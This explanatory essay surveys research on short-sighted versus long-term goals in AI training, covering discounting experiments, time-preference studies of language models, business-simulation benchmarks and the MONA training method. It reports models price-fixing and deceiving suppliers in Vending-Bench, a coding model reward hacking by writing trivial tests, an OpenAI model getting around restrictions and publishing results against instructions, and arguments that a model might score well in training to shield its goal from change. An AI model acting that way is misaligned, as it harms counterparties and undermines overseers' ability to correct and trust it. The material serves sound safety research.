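Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, ran a version of this test with very simple agents that chose each day to give or take. Giving reduced an agent's reward by 0.5 that day and increased it by 1 the next day. An agent that always gave received 0 a day, and one that always took received −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor γ to 0, so the agents were supposed to learn to take.

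Agents trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, almost always learned not to give. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large populations with frequent replacement, the agents often learned to give, even though each agent's own updates still counted only the present day's reward.

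One reason is that selection can compare agents over a longer period than a single update covers. But this can't explain why the agents also learned to give when selection took place after every step. The researchers suggest that an agent that gives today probably gave yesterday too, so it is benefiting from yesterday's gift when selection compares it with the others.

In an example adapted from their appendix, all five agents in a population give and earn 0, and each day selection replaces the worst agent with a copy of the best. One agent then switches to taking. It earns 0.5 that day because it still benefits from its last gift, so selection replaces another agent with a copy of it. But each taker earns −0.5 from its second day onwards, which is less than the established givers earn, and selection eventually replaces both takers with givers.

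Some agents learned to give through *Q-learning*, without any selection between them. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward each action brings, and the agent usually picks the action with the higher estimate. In 10 of 30 runs, the agents gave most of the time. The habit persisted in some runs that lasted 50,000 steps.

The agent's habits distort its estimates. While it mostly gives, an occasional take follows a gift and earns 0.5, so taking begins to look better. The agent then takes several times in a row, but every take after the first earns −0.5, so its estimate for taking drops until giving looks better again. In the runs where the agent settled on taking, its rare gifts nearly always followed a take and earned −1, so giving looked even worse.

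The Q-learning result depended on special starting conditions. The researchers gave each agent one artificial memory of taking and earning −0.5, and arranged for its first day to follow a gift. Without this setup, the agents always learned to take. The runs show that setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but they are weak evidence that Q-learning would often fail this way by accident.

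Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that learned to predict which articles users would click. Its recommendations changed what users were interested in and which users came back. Adding population-based training made the predictions improve faster but also made users' interests drift faster and further. When systems of equal accuracy were compared, population-based training increased the drift only if accuracy was above 60%.

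As a remedy, they rotated agents among copies of the environment, so that a different agent received each gift. With this rotation, no Q-learning agent learned to give most of the time, and giving fell to nearly its original level in most of the population runs. The rotation had no clear effect on drift in the news simulation.

Later discussions, including Carlsmith's and *Non-myopia stories*, rely on these 2020 experiments. The agents in the daily test had a policy consisting of one or two numbers, so it is unclear how often the same thing happens in a large language model. Developers apply a loose form of selection when they compare several training runs and keep the best, but *Non-myopia stories* doubts that this is strong enough to matter. Choosing one run out of 1,000 conveys at most about ten bits of information, while gradient updates adjust every number in the network many times.

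### Long-term goals that arise on their own

Even if the incentivised episode really lasts one week, the shop program could develop a longer-term goal as it learns its task. Carlsmith distinguishes this from cases where training favours a long-term goal because of how that goal makes a model reason about training. The next part covers those cases.

The main reason to expect goals that outlast a training episode is that, according to Carlsmith, goals don't come with time limits by default. A model that learns to solve maths problems in five minutes may acquire the goal "solve the problem I've been given", which doesn't expire after five minutes. *Non-myopia stories* makes a similar point about an AI that trainers reward for the stamps it collects each day. "Maximise stamps indefinitely" is simpler than "maximise stamps up until 11:59 pm today", because it doesn't have to specify a duration.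 If training tends to find simple goals, it may produce the indefinite one.

The simplicity argument is strongest for goals about outcomes. If a model's goal is for each of its answers to be honest, that goal doesn't extend past the answer, even though it mentions no time limit. Which goals are simple also depends on how the network represents the world. A program trained in a simulated shop that vanishes every Saturday night may have no concept of next week, so its goal wouldn't need a time limit to exclude it.

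A model can also learn a time limit in the wrong units. If trainers give an assistant 100 clicks to complete each task, it might learn to care about results within 100 clicks. In training, 100 clicks might always take ten minutes, but a user might later leave the assistant waiting for a month between two clicks. A goal that seemed to end with the episode would then cover a much longer period. Carlsmith thinks this uncertainty about units makes beyond-episode goals more likely, since a goal limited to the incentivised episode has to stop at a particular point in calendar time.

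Humans are a partial precedent. Evolution has run for only a few billion years, so it can't have selected anyone for the effects of their actions a trillion years ahead, but some people care about those effects. Many of them came to do so by reflecting on a messy set of ordinary desires and deciding what they implied. Carlsmith is reluctant to infer much about AI from this, because many capable people never reflect in this way, and others do but still choose short-term goals.

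Training may not produce goals that outlast the incentivised episode, because by definition no update depends on what happens afterwards. A model therefore loses nothing by ignoring later effects. A longer-term goal can also lower its score. If a program trained on a shop's weekly profit paid $800 for a staff course that helped only in later weeks, that week's profit would fall by $800 and the updates would make the choice less likely. Even a program that never made such a trade might waste effort thinking about later weeks.

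But these costs matter only if they arise during training. Suppose one training week in 1,000 offers a choice between profit now and profit later. A run of 500 weeks has about a 61% chance of containing no such choice. If it contains none, a program whose goal is profit forever would score the same as one whose goal is profit this week. Carlsmith uses *slack* to mean how far training lets a less than ideal goal survive.

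Trainers can reduce the slack by deliberately offering the staff course and penalising the program whenever it accepts. This is a form of *adversarial training*, in which trainers seek out situations where a model would go wrong and train it on them. Carlsmith considers it a real reason for optimism, as long as the model doesn't yet understand that it is in training. A model that does understand this might turn down the course to avoid an update that would change its long-term goal, so trainers could no longer conclude from its refusal that the goal was gone.

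The case for long-term goals arising on their own therefore depends heavily on when they form and what training and testing cover. It is strongest if a goal forms before anyone tests for it, in an environment where it does not reduce the model's reward, and lasts until the model understands its situation.

### Long-term goals that raise the score

Training might also favour a long-term goal because a model with that goal has reason to score well. *Non-myopia stories* sets out this argument, which it credits to Hubinger, with the stamp collector. Suppose the trainers reward stamps of any colour, but the AI wants only blue ones:

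1. The AI passes up other colours, so it scores badly.
2. It understands that low scores will lead to updates that change its goal.
3. If it cares only about today's blue stamps, it has no reason to prevent this.
4. If it cared about blue stamps indefinitely, it would have reason to collect every colour now, so that it would still want blue stamps later.
5. The longer-term goal therefore earns a higher score, and the updates may move the AI towards it.

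An update could instead make the AI want stamps of every colour, as the trainers intended. Hubinger argues that correcting a goal may be hard when the intended one is complicated, while removing a time limit may be a small change. With stamps, correcting the colour looks about as easy as removing the deadline. The argument is stronger for an intended goal such as "help the user as a thoughtful colleague would".

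Carlsmith doubts that training could produce such a goal. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes a network in tiny steps, each in the direction that improves the current score. Suppose the updates will continue for another three months. Extending the AI's concern from one day to two gives it no reason to protect its goal, because training can still change that goal on both days. Extending the AI's concern raises the score only once that concern reaches past the end of training. Carlsmith compares this to turning a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family into someone devoted to the distant future by slightly adjusting the connections in his brain.

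He doesn't rule it out, because intuitions about what small steps can achieve are unreliable. People have made the same objection to the evolution of the eye, and a large network has so many parameters that an unexpected gradual route may exist. A mixed case is easier to imagine. If a weak long-term drive has arisen by itself and gives the model some reason to score well, ordinary updates could gradually strengthen it.

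Redwood Research gives another reason for doubt. A model that seeks high scores for a later purpose needs extra reasoning to connect the two, and to stop seeking high scores when they no longer serve that purpose. If this reasoning never changes what the model does in training, it may disappear or never develop. The model would then seek high scores for their own sake.

This route would also change how much instrumental convergence the argument requires. If long-term goals arise by chance, it matters how many of them would give a model reason to score well in training. If training favours the goals that do, a model could end up with one even if such goals are rare. But Carlsmith notes that some of them would be fairly harmless. For example, a model that wanted its developers to get pay rises would also try to score well, if high scores led to rises.

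### Long episodes and early feedback

Training could produce a long-term goal by accident, but developers may also want a model that works towards results months or years away. Carlsmith compares two ways to train such a model. Developers could make the episodes longer, or keep them short and reward behaviour that seems likely to lead to good results later.

When episodes last a month, the training updates depend on what actually happened during that month. They don't directly push the model to care about what happens afterwards, and a model that gave up reward within the month for something later would score worse. The basic argument against beyond-episode goals therefore applies to long episodes as much as to short ones.

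Carlsmith still thinks that longer episodes make such goals somewhat more likely. Training on longer episodes gives a model more practice at predicting and attending to distant consequences, and the model could use those habits to pursue a long-term goal. He also has a hunch that a model with goals for the next month would more readily develop goals for the indefinite future than one with goals for the next five minutes, though he says he can't justify it.

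Running a thousand year-long episodes one after another would take a thousand years, and finishing them in one year would require a thousand companies in parallel. Simulation can make this faster. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) describes SMB Bench, a replayable simulation of a company's buying desk in which an agent has to deal with customer retention, supplier reliability and limited working capital. But a simulator contains only the consequences its designers thought to include.

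The alternative is to base rewards on forecasts, such as the shop owner's ratings of how much each week's decisions will add to ten-year profit. Carlsmith argues that if the owner judges well and is hard to manipulate, a program that pursues the profits could do as well as one that seeks high ratings, or better, because it wastes no effort on predicting her ratings. *Non-myopia stories* describes a similar case, in which a programmer scores each new feature a coding AI builds by guessing how many users it will attract. The AI learns to make its own estimates and to choose features that will increase the number of users long after the episode.

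If this works, the trainers have deliberately created a beyond-episode goal. Carlsmith finds it more worrying than training on long episodes, partly because episode length no longer limits how far ahead the model learns to look, since a rating given within days can concern results ten years away.

He also expects forecasts to be less useful than later outcomes for distinguishing one long-term goal from another. Suppose the owner rates two plans equally because each seems likely to earn $50,000 over three years, but one would ruin the neighbouring shops and she can't see this from the week's decisions. A program that pursues profit even if it harms the neighbours will get the same ratings as one that pursues profit without harming them, so she can't know which she has trained. If she set the reward after three years, it could reflect the harm.

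Carlsmith calls such forecasts "noisier", but the harder problem in this example is that an owner who can't see the harm will miss it every time, so the errors won't average out over many ratings as random ones would. Month-long episodes don't show what happens in later months either, but they don't reward the program for aiming at that unchecked period.

### Rewards that arrive after the episode

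A model's goal might also be reward itself. Redwood Research notes that if the goal is reward for the current episode only, how far ahead it extends depends on how long the model takes the episode to be. If a model is trained on one-week episodes and its owner then runs it for ten years with a single score at the end, the same goal could cover all ten years.

It also matters whether the model cares about scores that someone changes afterwards. Suppose one plan earns the shop program a score of 80. Another earns 70, but the owner promises to raise it to 100 a month later if the customers are happy. If the program thinks she will do so with probability q, the second plan has an expected final score of 70 + 30q, which is above 80 when q is more than 1/3. Suppose q is 1/2:

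| What the program wants | Plan it chooses |
|---|---|
| The highest score on record when the week ends | The first |
| The highest final score for this week's work, whenever she sets it | The second |
| The highest score that the training updates will use | The second, if the updates wait for her revision |

If nobody revises scores during training, these three goals lead to the same behaviour, so training gives no reason to expect one over another. If the trainers do revise scores and update the program on the new ones, the incentivised episode becomes a month long. They might well want to do this, because a score is more accurate once the results are known.

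Redwood Research mentions a more speculative case. A model that seeks reward, no matter when it arrives, might expect a future AI to take control and reward it retroactively for helping. The model could then act much like one with a long-term goal, even though its only goal is reward for its current actions.

Researchers have begun to measure reward-seeking, but not yet how far into the future it extends. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a model on invented documents that made opposite claims about what its *grader*, the automated process that scores it, rewards. They then checked whether the copies behaved differently. Among versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training, later ones generally had a stronger tendency to side with the grader. The researchers note that their measure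 can't distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for some later purpose.

*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up to that study, says current models probably seek approval for its own sake. It proposes testing this by changing a model's beliefs about whether the grader has any power over the model's assumed long-term goal, while leaving its beliefs about what the grader rewards unchanged. A model that seeks approval for its own sake should behave the same either way, but one that seeks it for a later purpose should stop seeking approval from a grader that can't affect that purpose.

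## How language models handle near and distant outcomes

Researchers can't observe a language model's goals directly, so they study its choices and actions. Some ask it to choose between sooner and later sums of money, while others give it a task that covers months of simulated time, such as running a shop. Both kinds of result are easy to overinterpret. A model that prefers larger, later sums may still run the shop badly. If it runs the shop well for a year, that could be only because it was instructed to.

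### Money now or money later

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave several language models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure impatience in people. It has 27 questions, such as whether you would prefer $31 today or $85 in seven days. The scoring assumes hyperbolic discounting, in which an amount A after D days is worth A/(1 + kD) now, so a higher k means less patience. Someone who takes the $31 must have a k above about 0.25. The answers to the other questions narrow the estimate.

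In an earlier study, people who didn't use drugs had a discount rate (k) of about 0.013, and heroin patients had one of about 0.025. The models' rates ranged from 0.0016 to 0.0041, or about an eighth to a third of the rate for people who didn't use drugs. The highest rate came from a run in which Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, had to answer as a heroin patient. Without that role, the models' rates were about an eighth to a fifth of the rate for people who didn't use drugs.

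The researchers then measured k in a second way. They kept the immediate sum and the delay fixed and varied the later sum until the model changed its answer. This gave a very different result for the same model:

| Who chose, and how researchers measured it | k | Value today of $100 in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| People who didn't use drugs, questionnaire | 0.013 | $72 |
| Claude and Gemini, questionnaire | 0.0016 | $95 |
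| Qwen3-4B, questionnaire | 0.0025 | $93 |
| Qwen3-4B, switching points (median) | 0.018 | $65 |

Qwen3-4B is less patient than people when measured by the second method. Its switching points were also erratic. In one case the model chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but switched when the later sum rose to $925, and it gave almost the same justification both times. When the researchers told it to reason before answering, it changed its answer on only 10 of the 27 questions, even though they raised the later sum to as much as 20 times the immediate one. For example, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week.

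Language models score as several times more patient than people on questionnaires, but these scores don't show that the models have a stable preference for waiting.

### Why the measurements conflict

Earlier studies often found that language models strongly preferred sooner rewards to later ones. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), every model tested discounted the future more steeply than people do, for sums of up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) estimated high discount rates for GPT that varied with the language of the prompt. GPT's choices implied that a dollar a year away was worth 31 to 34 cents today in languages that require speakers to mark the future grammatically, and 34 to 37 cents in languages that don't.

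The models had changed by 2026, but the comparison group matters too. Extending the human discount rate (k = 0.013) to a full year makes a dollar received at the end of that year worth only 17 cents today. By that standard, the GPT of 2023 was already more patient than people.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) tested which curve best describes how models discount delayed rewards. Models chose between $1,000 now and various sums after delays of one to 60 months, and the researchers used these choices to estimate the later sum each model valued the same as $1,000 now. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. The hyperbolic fit improved with scale across models.

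The paper infers that larger models place considerable weight on future value, but the shape of a discount curve doesn't determine how steep it is. A hyperbolic agent with a discount parameter k of 1 per month gives a reward five years away less than 2% of its full weight, while an exponential agent with a monthly discount factor of 0.99 gives it 55%. The main analysis also left out models whose answers produced no consistent curve, so it can't show how common consistent discounting is.

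Later results suggest that consistent discounting may not be common in language models. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied the premium for waiting and the length of the delay. In most of the models it tested, including several that reason before they answer, willingness to wait did not regularly rise with the premium and fall with the delay. A fitted value of the discount parameter k means little for such models.

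Instructions can also change how models choose between sooner and later rewards. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on a list of choices, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. Each model reported where it would first switch to the later option. The researchers repeated the test after telling each model to be future-oriented or present-oriented, then compared the discount factors implied by its answers. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini, both of which reason before answering, came close to the largest difference the scale allowed, 0.33.

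The other models failed in different ways. Grok-3 and Google's Gemma gave the same answer in every trial, a small Llama model gave scattered answers, and GPT-4o sometimes became less patient when told to be future-oriented. The two responsive models favoured later rewards when told to act as a finance minister or an AI, and sooner rewards in a disaster.

These studies used different models, sums, delays and wording, so one can't simply average their results. Choices about money also depend on more than patience. A person who can invest at a high rate has reason to take cash early even if they care equally about every year of their life. The results don't support assigning language models a single discount rate, and they give even less support for using such a rate to infer how far ahead an agent would plan when running a business.

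### Choosing under a deadline

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models use a time horizon when given one. Each prompt offered $20,000 in six months or a larger sum, between $100,000 and $500,000, in ten years. Some prompts stated no time horizon, and the others stated one of nine, from one month to 50 years. The 960 prompts also varied in the size of the reward, the order and labels of the options, and the description of the situation.

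With a deadline of one, two or five years, only the $20,000 arrives in time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model the researchers studied most closely, still chose the ten-year option between 47% and 53% of the time. It was mostly choosing whichever option was listed first, rather than guessing. When the researchers swapped the order, its choice stayed the same in only 6% of pairs at one year, none at two years and 6% at five.

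Several frontier models did much better. The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 chose the option that could pay out in time in 95% to 100% of cases. The prompts without a deadline serve as a control:

| Model | Chose the ten-year option with no deadline | Chose it with a deadline of 1–5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 96% | about 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94% | 0% |
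| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0% |

Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 usually waited for the larger sum by default, but stopped when the prompt set a deadline that ruled out waiting. An instruction can therefore override the default, whatever causes it. A model that cared about its own wealth in year ten would have had a reason to resist the deadline, though it had nothing real to gain because the question was hypothetical.

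For some models, the apparent default depended on the order of the options. With no deadline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year option 94% of the time when it was listed second and 17% when it was listed first, so its overall rate of 55% reflects option order rather than near-indecision.

The researchers suspect that the Claude models follow a crude rule, "under ten years, take the short option", instead of working out what can arrive in time. Some smaller Claude models did become erratic with deadlines of 20 and 50 years. But because the larger payment always arrives after ten years, the crude rule and the correct one give the same answer at every deadline between six months and ten years. If the larger payment arrived in year three instead, a model following the crude rule would wrongly take the short option when given a five-year deadline.

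### Shifting the preference from inside

The researchers also looked for the source of these choices inside Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. They copied activity from one prompt into the model's processing of another and recorded when its answer changed. They then trained probes to detect a short-term or long-term preference from the activity. Several methods pointed to the upper half of the network, especially one component in layer 24. A probe at layer 26 distinguished the two preferences with 99.2% accuracy.

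*Steering* a model means adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity while it runs. In one experiment, steering at the best setting multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4, which would raise the probability of the long-term answer from 50% to 77%. In open-ended writing, the model gave advice about dealing with emergencies first when steered in one direction and about strategy when steered in the other. Stronger steering made the writing worse.

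Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22, below the layer where the probe read the preference best, so the best place to detect a preference isn't necessarily the best place to change it. The same region also carried information about whether a chain of reasoning contained errors, so it isn't dedicated to patience.

The researchers call the steering evidence suggestive. They did the internal analysis on one small model and based most of it on one financial task. The analysis shows that outside intervention can influence how this model writes about time and makes choices involving it. We don't yet know whether the same intervention would change what a larger model does over weeks of work.

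### A year in charge of a vending machine

Running a business for a simulated year is a more demanding test, because early decisions affect later ones. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tested models on running a simulated vending machine, which involved ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each job is easy by itself, but a full run involves over 20 million tokens.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes failed badly. They misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into long, irrelevant loops from which they rarely recovered. Petersson found no clear link between when a model failed and when its *context window*, the limited amount of text it can take in at once, filled up.

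Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, later released a harder version, in which suppliers may cheat, deliveries may fail and customers may demand refunds. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* scores each model by its bank balance at the end of the year. In September 2026, the company added three new models in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Every model starts with $500, and the averages cover five or six runs each:

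| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |

Progress has been quick. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 when it led the table earlier in the year, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Small gaps between models mean little, though. Opus 5 leads Opus 4.7 by about $250, with a stated margin of error of about $2,100.

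*Vending-Bench 2*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000. GPT-6 Astra reaches about a quarter of that. The estimate is a calculation rather than a record of anyone's earnings, but it suggests that a model can keep a business going for a year without running it well. GPT-5.1, for instance, paid a supplier that turned out to have gone out of business, and bought cans of soda for $2.40 each.

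Agents have done worse with real businesses. In its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), Andon Labs wrote that none of its agents running real vending machines had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff. They struggled with long-term planning and often put pleasing customers ahead of profit. One introduced credits for its happy-hour prices that amounted to a loan on terrible terms. In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, newer agents invent and run real businesses of their own. One shop that Andon Labs displays prints funeral programmes and has made two sales and lost $503. The others shown with sales figures have also lost money, and none has made more than four sales.

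Higher scores in the simulation have come with dishonest conduct. Opus 4.6 arranged price-fixing with rival machines. Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke truces and ignored refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). The three models that Andon Labs added in September didn't collude, but all of them deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

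The prompt tells the model to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance after one year, so the year-long goal and some of the encouragement to cheat come from the experimenters. The leaderboard gives every model the same goal, so it can't show how the length of the goal affects conduct. Testing that would require running the same model with a one-week target and comparing the results. A model that cheated suppliers only under the short target would be giving up later goodwill for present profit. One that cheated more under the long target would be more like the agents in the arguments about power.

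### Losing the goal along the way

An agent can start with the right long-term goal and later stop following it, which researchers call *goal drift*. Suppose a shop owner asks a program for the highest ten-year profit without breaking promises, and three months later asks it to clear some old stock. A program that has drifted might treat clearing the stock as its only goal. Or it might keep the profit goal but drop the condition about promises, which would be more dangerous.

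OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that earlier models sometimes treated a user's guidance during a task as a new goal and lost sight of the original request or earlier limits. OpenAI presents Astra as better at taking on new requirements while keeping track of the overall task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. When the company trained a model specifically to remember them, the model behaved as intended for longer.

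This result suggests that much of the drift came from forgetting. A reminder should bring a forgetful agent back to its task, just as Serval's model corrected its count within two steps of being told the right number. A reminder would help less if the agent had acquired a different goal. Tests of drift are therefore more informative if they include a reminder partway through.

Agents may also lose track of limits more easily than objectives. A coding agent sees its objective again each time a test fails, but an instruction such as "don't publish this" may appear only once, thousands of steps earlier. If that is the reason, repeating the limits should help more than repeating the goal. This explanation calls for some caution, because the failures in the original Vending-Bench weren't linked to the context window filling up, so having too much to remember can't be their only cause.

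Drift is some evidence against the idea that present models reliably pursue distant goals of their own. A model that loses track of an instruction within one long run would presumably have trouble keeping its own goal for years. But a goal that training had built into the network's weights wouldn't depend on remembering an instruction, so drift is weaker evidence against goals of that kind.

### OpenAI's long-running model

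OpenAI's July 2026 report describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. The company had announced about two months earlier that it had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. During limited internal use, the model sometimes got around OpenAI's restrictions, and the company suspended access.

OpenAI attributes the problem mainly to persistence. When earlier models hit a limit, they stopped and returned to the user, but this model often kept trying. In one case, it was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post the results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions and submitted them publicly. Other contestants then built on its method.

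The model had two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one. The public submission completed the contest task, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it served any further purpose. An ordinary tool that goes too far in completing its task could behave the same way if it were more capable.

The report's main safety lesson is that in long runs, a check that approves or blocks single actions can miss a series of acceptable-looking steps that leads to something nobody would approve. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it and alert the user. OpenAI also built new tests from the failures it had seen, because its existing tests hadn't caught them.

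OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI was reporting on its own system and gave no failure rates. It also notes that the model wouldn't always attempt the same action again, because of chance and because the situations were imperfectly reconstructed. The replay shows an improvement on known problems but is weaker evidence about new ones.

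### Distant goal, persistence or imitation?

A model that lies to a supplier or keeps working past a limit might be pursuing a distant goal of its own. It might also be persisting with the task it has, or acting as people in its training text act in similar situations. These explanations can all fit the same run, but they predict different responses to changes in the test:

| Change | Distant goal of its own | Persistence on the task | Imitation |
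|---|---|---|---|
| The user cancels the task | Looks for other ways to advance the goal | Stops | Does what the character would do |
| The last day that counts arrives | May prepare for next year | Sells off stock and orders nothing | May restock, as shopkeepers do |
| The prompt changes the model's role but not its target | Pursues the same aim | Pursues the same target | Behaves differently |

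Imitation best explains the questionnaire results. DeepSeek-reasoner gave more patient answers in the role of a finance minister and less patient ones in a disaster scenario. In the study by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, the larger model, Qwen3-8B, chose to wait on 22 of 27 questions when it reasoned in the role of a heroin patient. It agreed to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had at once. Real heroin patients are less willing to wait than other people, but the model wrote about building better habits and staying focused on recovery, as many published accounts of addiction do. Imitation could also explain the hyperbolic discount curves in *Utility Engineering*, since people discount that way too.

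Persistence explains OpenAI's case better. The public submission helped complete the contest task, which earlier, less persistent models gave up on. Training that rewards finishing a task and gives no weight to what happens afterwards is also likely to produce persistence. But persistence doesn't explain everything in the report. In one replayed run, the model noticed a resource was missing and began exploring other machines without a good reason.

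The vending-machine runs are harder to classify. The instruction to do whatever it takes encourages persistence, and the model may be imitating the ruthless traders common in stories or the simulated suppliers that cheat. It may also treat the run as a game. Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at Cambridge, told Sky News that models now have a pretty good grasp of their situation, so success at deceiving imaginary suppliers is weak evidence of how a model would treat real ones.

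Some stated preferences point towards lasting goals. *Utility Engineering* asked models to compare many possible outcomes, including futures in which their own preferences had reversed. Larger models were less willing to accept reversals of strong preferences, which matches Bostrom's prediction that agents will try to keep their goals. They also generally rated outcomes lower if those outcomes gave an AI coercive power. The study notes that these results don't show present models actively resisting changes to their values. Models' answers about money shift with the order of the options, so their answers about their own future need to be checked for the same effect before anyone gives them much weight.

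None of this rules out a hidden distant goal, because a model with one could also do well at assigned tasks. Better evidence of such a goal would be a model repeatedly giving up some success on unrelated tasks to gain the same later advantage, without being instructed to. Neither persistence nor imitation would easily explain that.

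## Ways to limit how far ahead an agent optimises

Making an agent impatient weakens its reasons to gather resources or resist shutdown, but it also rules out most work that takes time. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to get far-sighted work from an agent that doesn't optimise far ahead. One option is to reward it according to a person's forecasts of the results of its actions, instead of the results themselves. Another is to make it plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Some researchers doubt that anyone could show a very capable long-term planner to be safe, and want the law to forbid building one.

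### Foresight from an overseer

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposed a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It targets *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour that its designers wouldn't want. Sometimes this takes only one action, as when a chatbot flatters a user. *Multi-step* reward hacking takes at least two actions that earn the high return only in combination.

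Suppose the shop program keeps the shop's books, and its reward is the profit they show. It could spend $50 this week changing the accounts so that refunds no longer appear, then report $100 more profit in every later week. The owner might look at the new accounts, see nothing wrong, and be misled about the shop's profit from then on.

Three objectives treat this opportunity differently. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to maximise its expected discounted return:

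r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Myopic training keeps only the present reward, r₀. MONA adds one term to that:

r₀ + A₀

Here A₀ is the overseer's approval, her estimate of how much the action will help later. She gives it without waiting to see what happens.

The staff course is a useful comparison, because its later gains are real. Suppose the owner expects it to bring in $10,000 over the ten years, slightly less than it would, and sees no benefit in the new accounts. With all weeks counting equally, the program's scores are:

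| Action in the first week | Reported profit that week | Later reported profit | Approval | Ordinary score | Myopic score | MONA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for the course | −$800 | $10,380 | $10,000 | $9,580 | −$800 | $9,200 |
| Change the accounts | −$50 | $51,900 | $0 | $51,850 | −$50 | −$50 |

The ordinary program pays for the course and changes the accounts, the myopic one does neither, and under MONA the program pays for the course but leaves the accounts alone. This works even if the owner doesn't recognise the change as cheating, as long as she sees no good reason for it. But if she mistakenly thought the new accounts would save more than $50 of work, the program would gain by changing them.

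Paul Christiano had already proposed rewarding an agent for approval in 2014, under the name "approval-directed agents". MONA also resembles process supervision, except that MONA gives a step no credit for making later steps score well. Process supervision as developers now use it usually does give that credit, because it trains the agent to maximise the sum of its scores for all the steps.

### What the agent has reason to control

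Farquhar and colleagues state the difference as a theorem about incentives. In their diagram, arrows run from each action to the state it produces, and from each state to the next state and to its own reward. An agent has a *control incentive* over something in the diagram if a path of arrows leads from the agent's action, through that thing, to a quantity that counts towards the agent's score.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the score for an action includes every later reward in the episode. The action also affects all later states, so the agent has a control incentive over those states and rewards until the episode ends. For a MONA agent, the score includes only the immediate reward and the approval. The agent has a control incentive over those two and over the state its action directly produces, but over nothing later. Its action still affects later states, but they don't affect the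 score for that action.

Even when the theorem holds, the agent has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by persuading the overseer that an action will turn out well. The theorem describes what the training objective rewards, not the goals a neural network ends up with. It also assumes that approval doesn't depend on later states, which trainers have to ensure.

### Three experiments

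Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the two that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, both methods received the same score for each step. They differed only in whether the score for the second step could influence what the model learned to do in the first.

In one setting, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A separate copy of the model rated the tests for correctness but was not told to check how much of the problem they covered. The code's score was mainly the share of the model's own tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. The researchers also ran the code on better tests that the model never saw.

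Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. When asked for code to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. It earned a high measured reward but did badly on the hidden tests, where the MONA model did better despite earning less measured reward. This pattern appeared across ten training runs for each method. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer because it could already solve such problems and would otherwise have had little to learn.

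MONA removes the reward for making tests easy, but that alone doesn't explain why the model wrote good tests, since an easy test can be just as correct as a hard one. When the podcast host Daniel Filan asked David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, about this, Lindner thought the rating model probably gave higher scores to more thorough tests, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team hadn't tried a rater that ignored coverage completely. Something else has to make the model more likely to write good tests, whether that is the overseer's preferences or the model's existing habits.

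The loan experiment gave the model invented applications and asked it to accept or reject each one without considering nationality. The model first rewrote the application, with a monitor penalising any reference to nationality, and then made its decision from the rewritten version alone. The researchers built the data so that an applicant's cash flow predicted the right answer 70% of the time and nationality predicted it 100%. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that relied on cash flow could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

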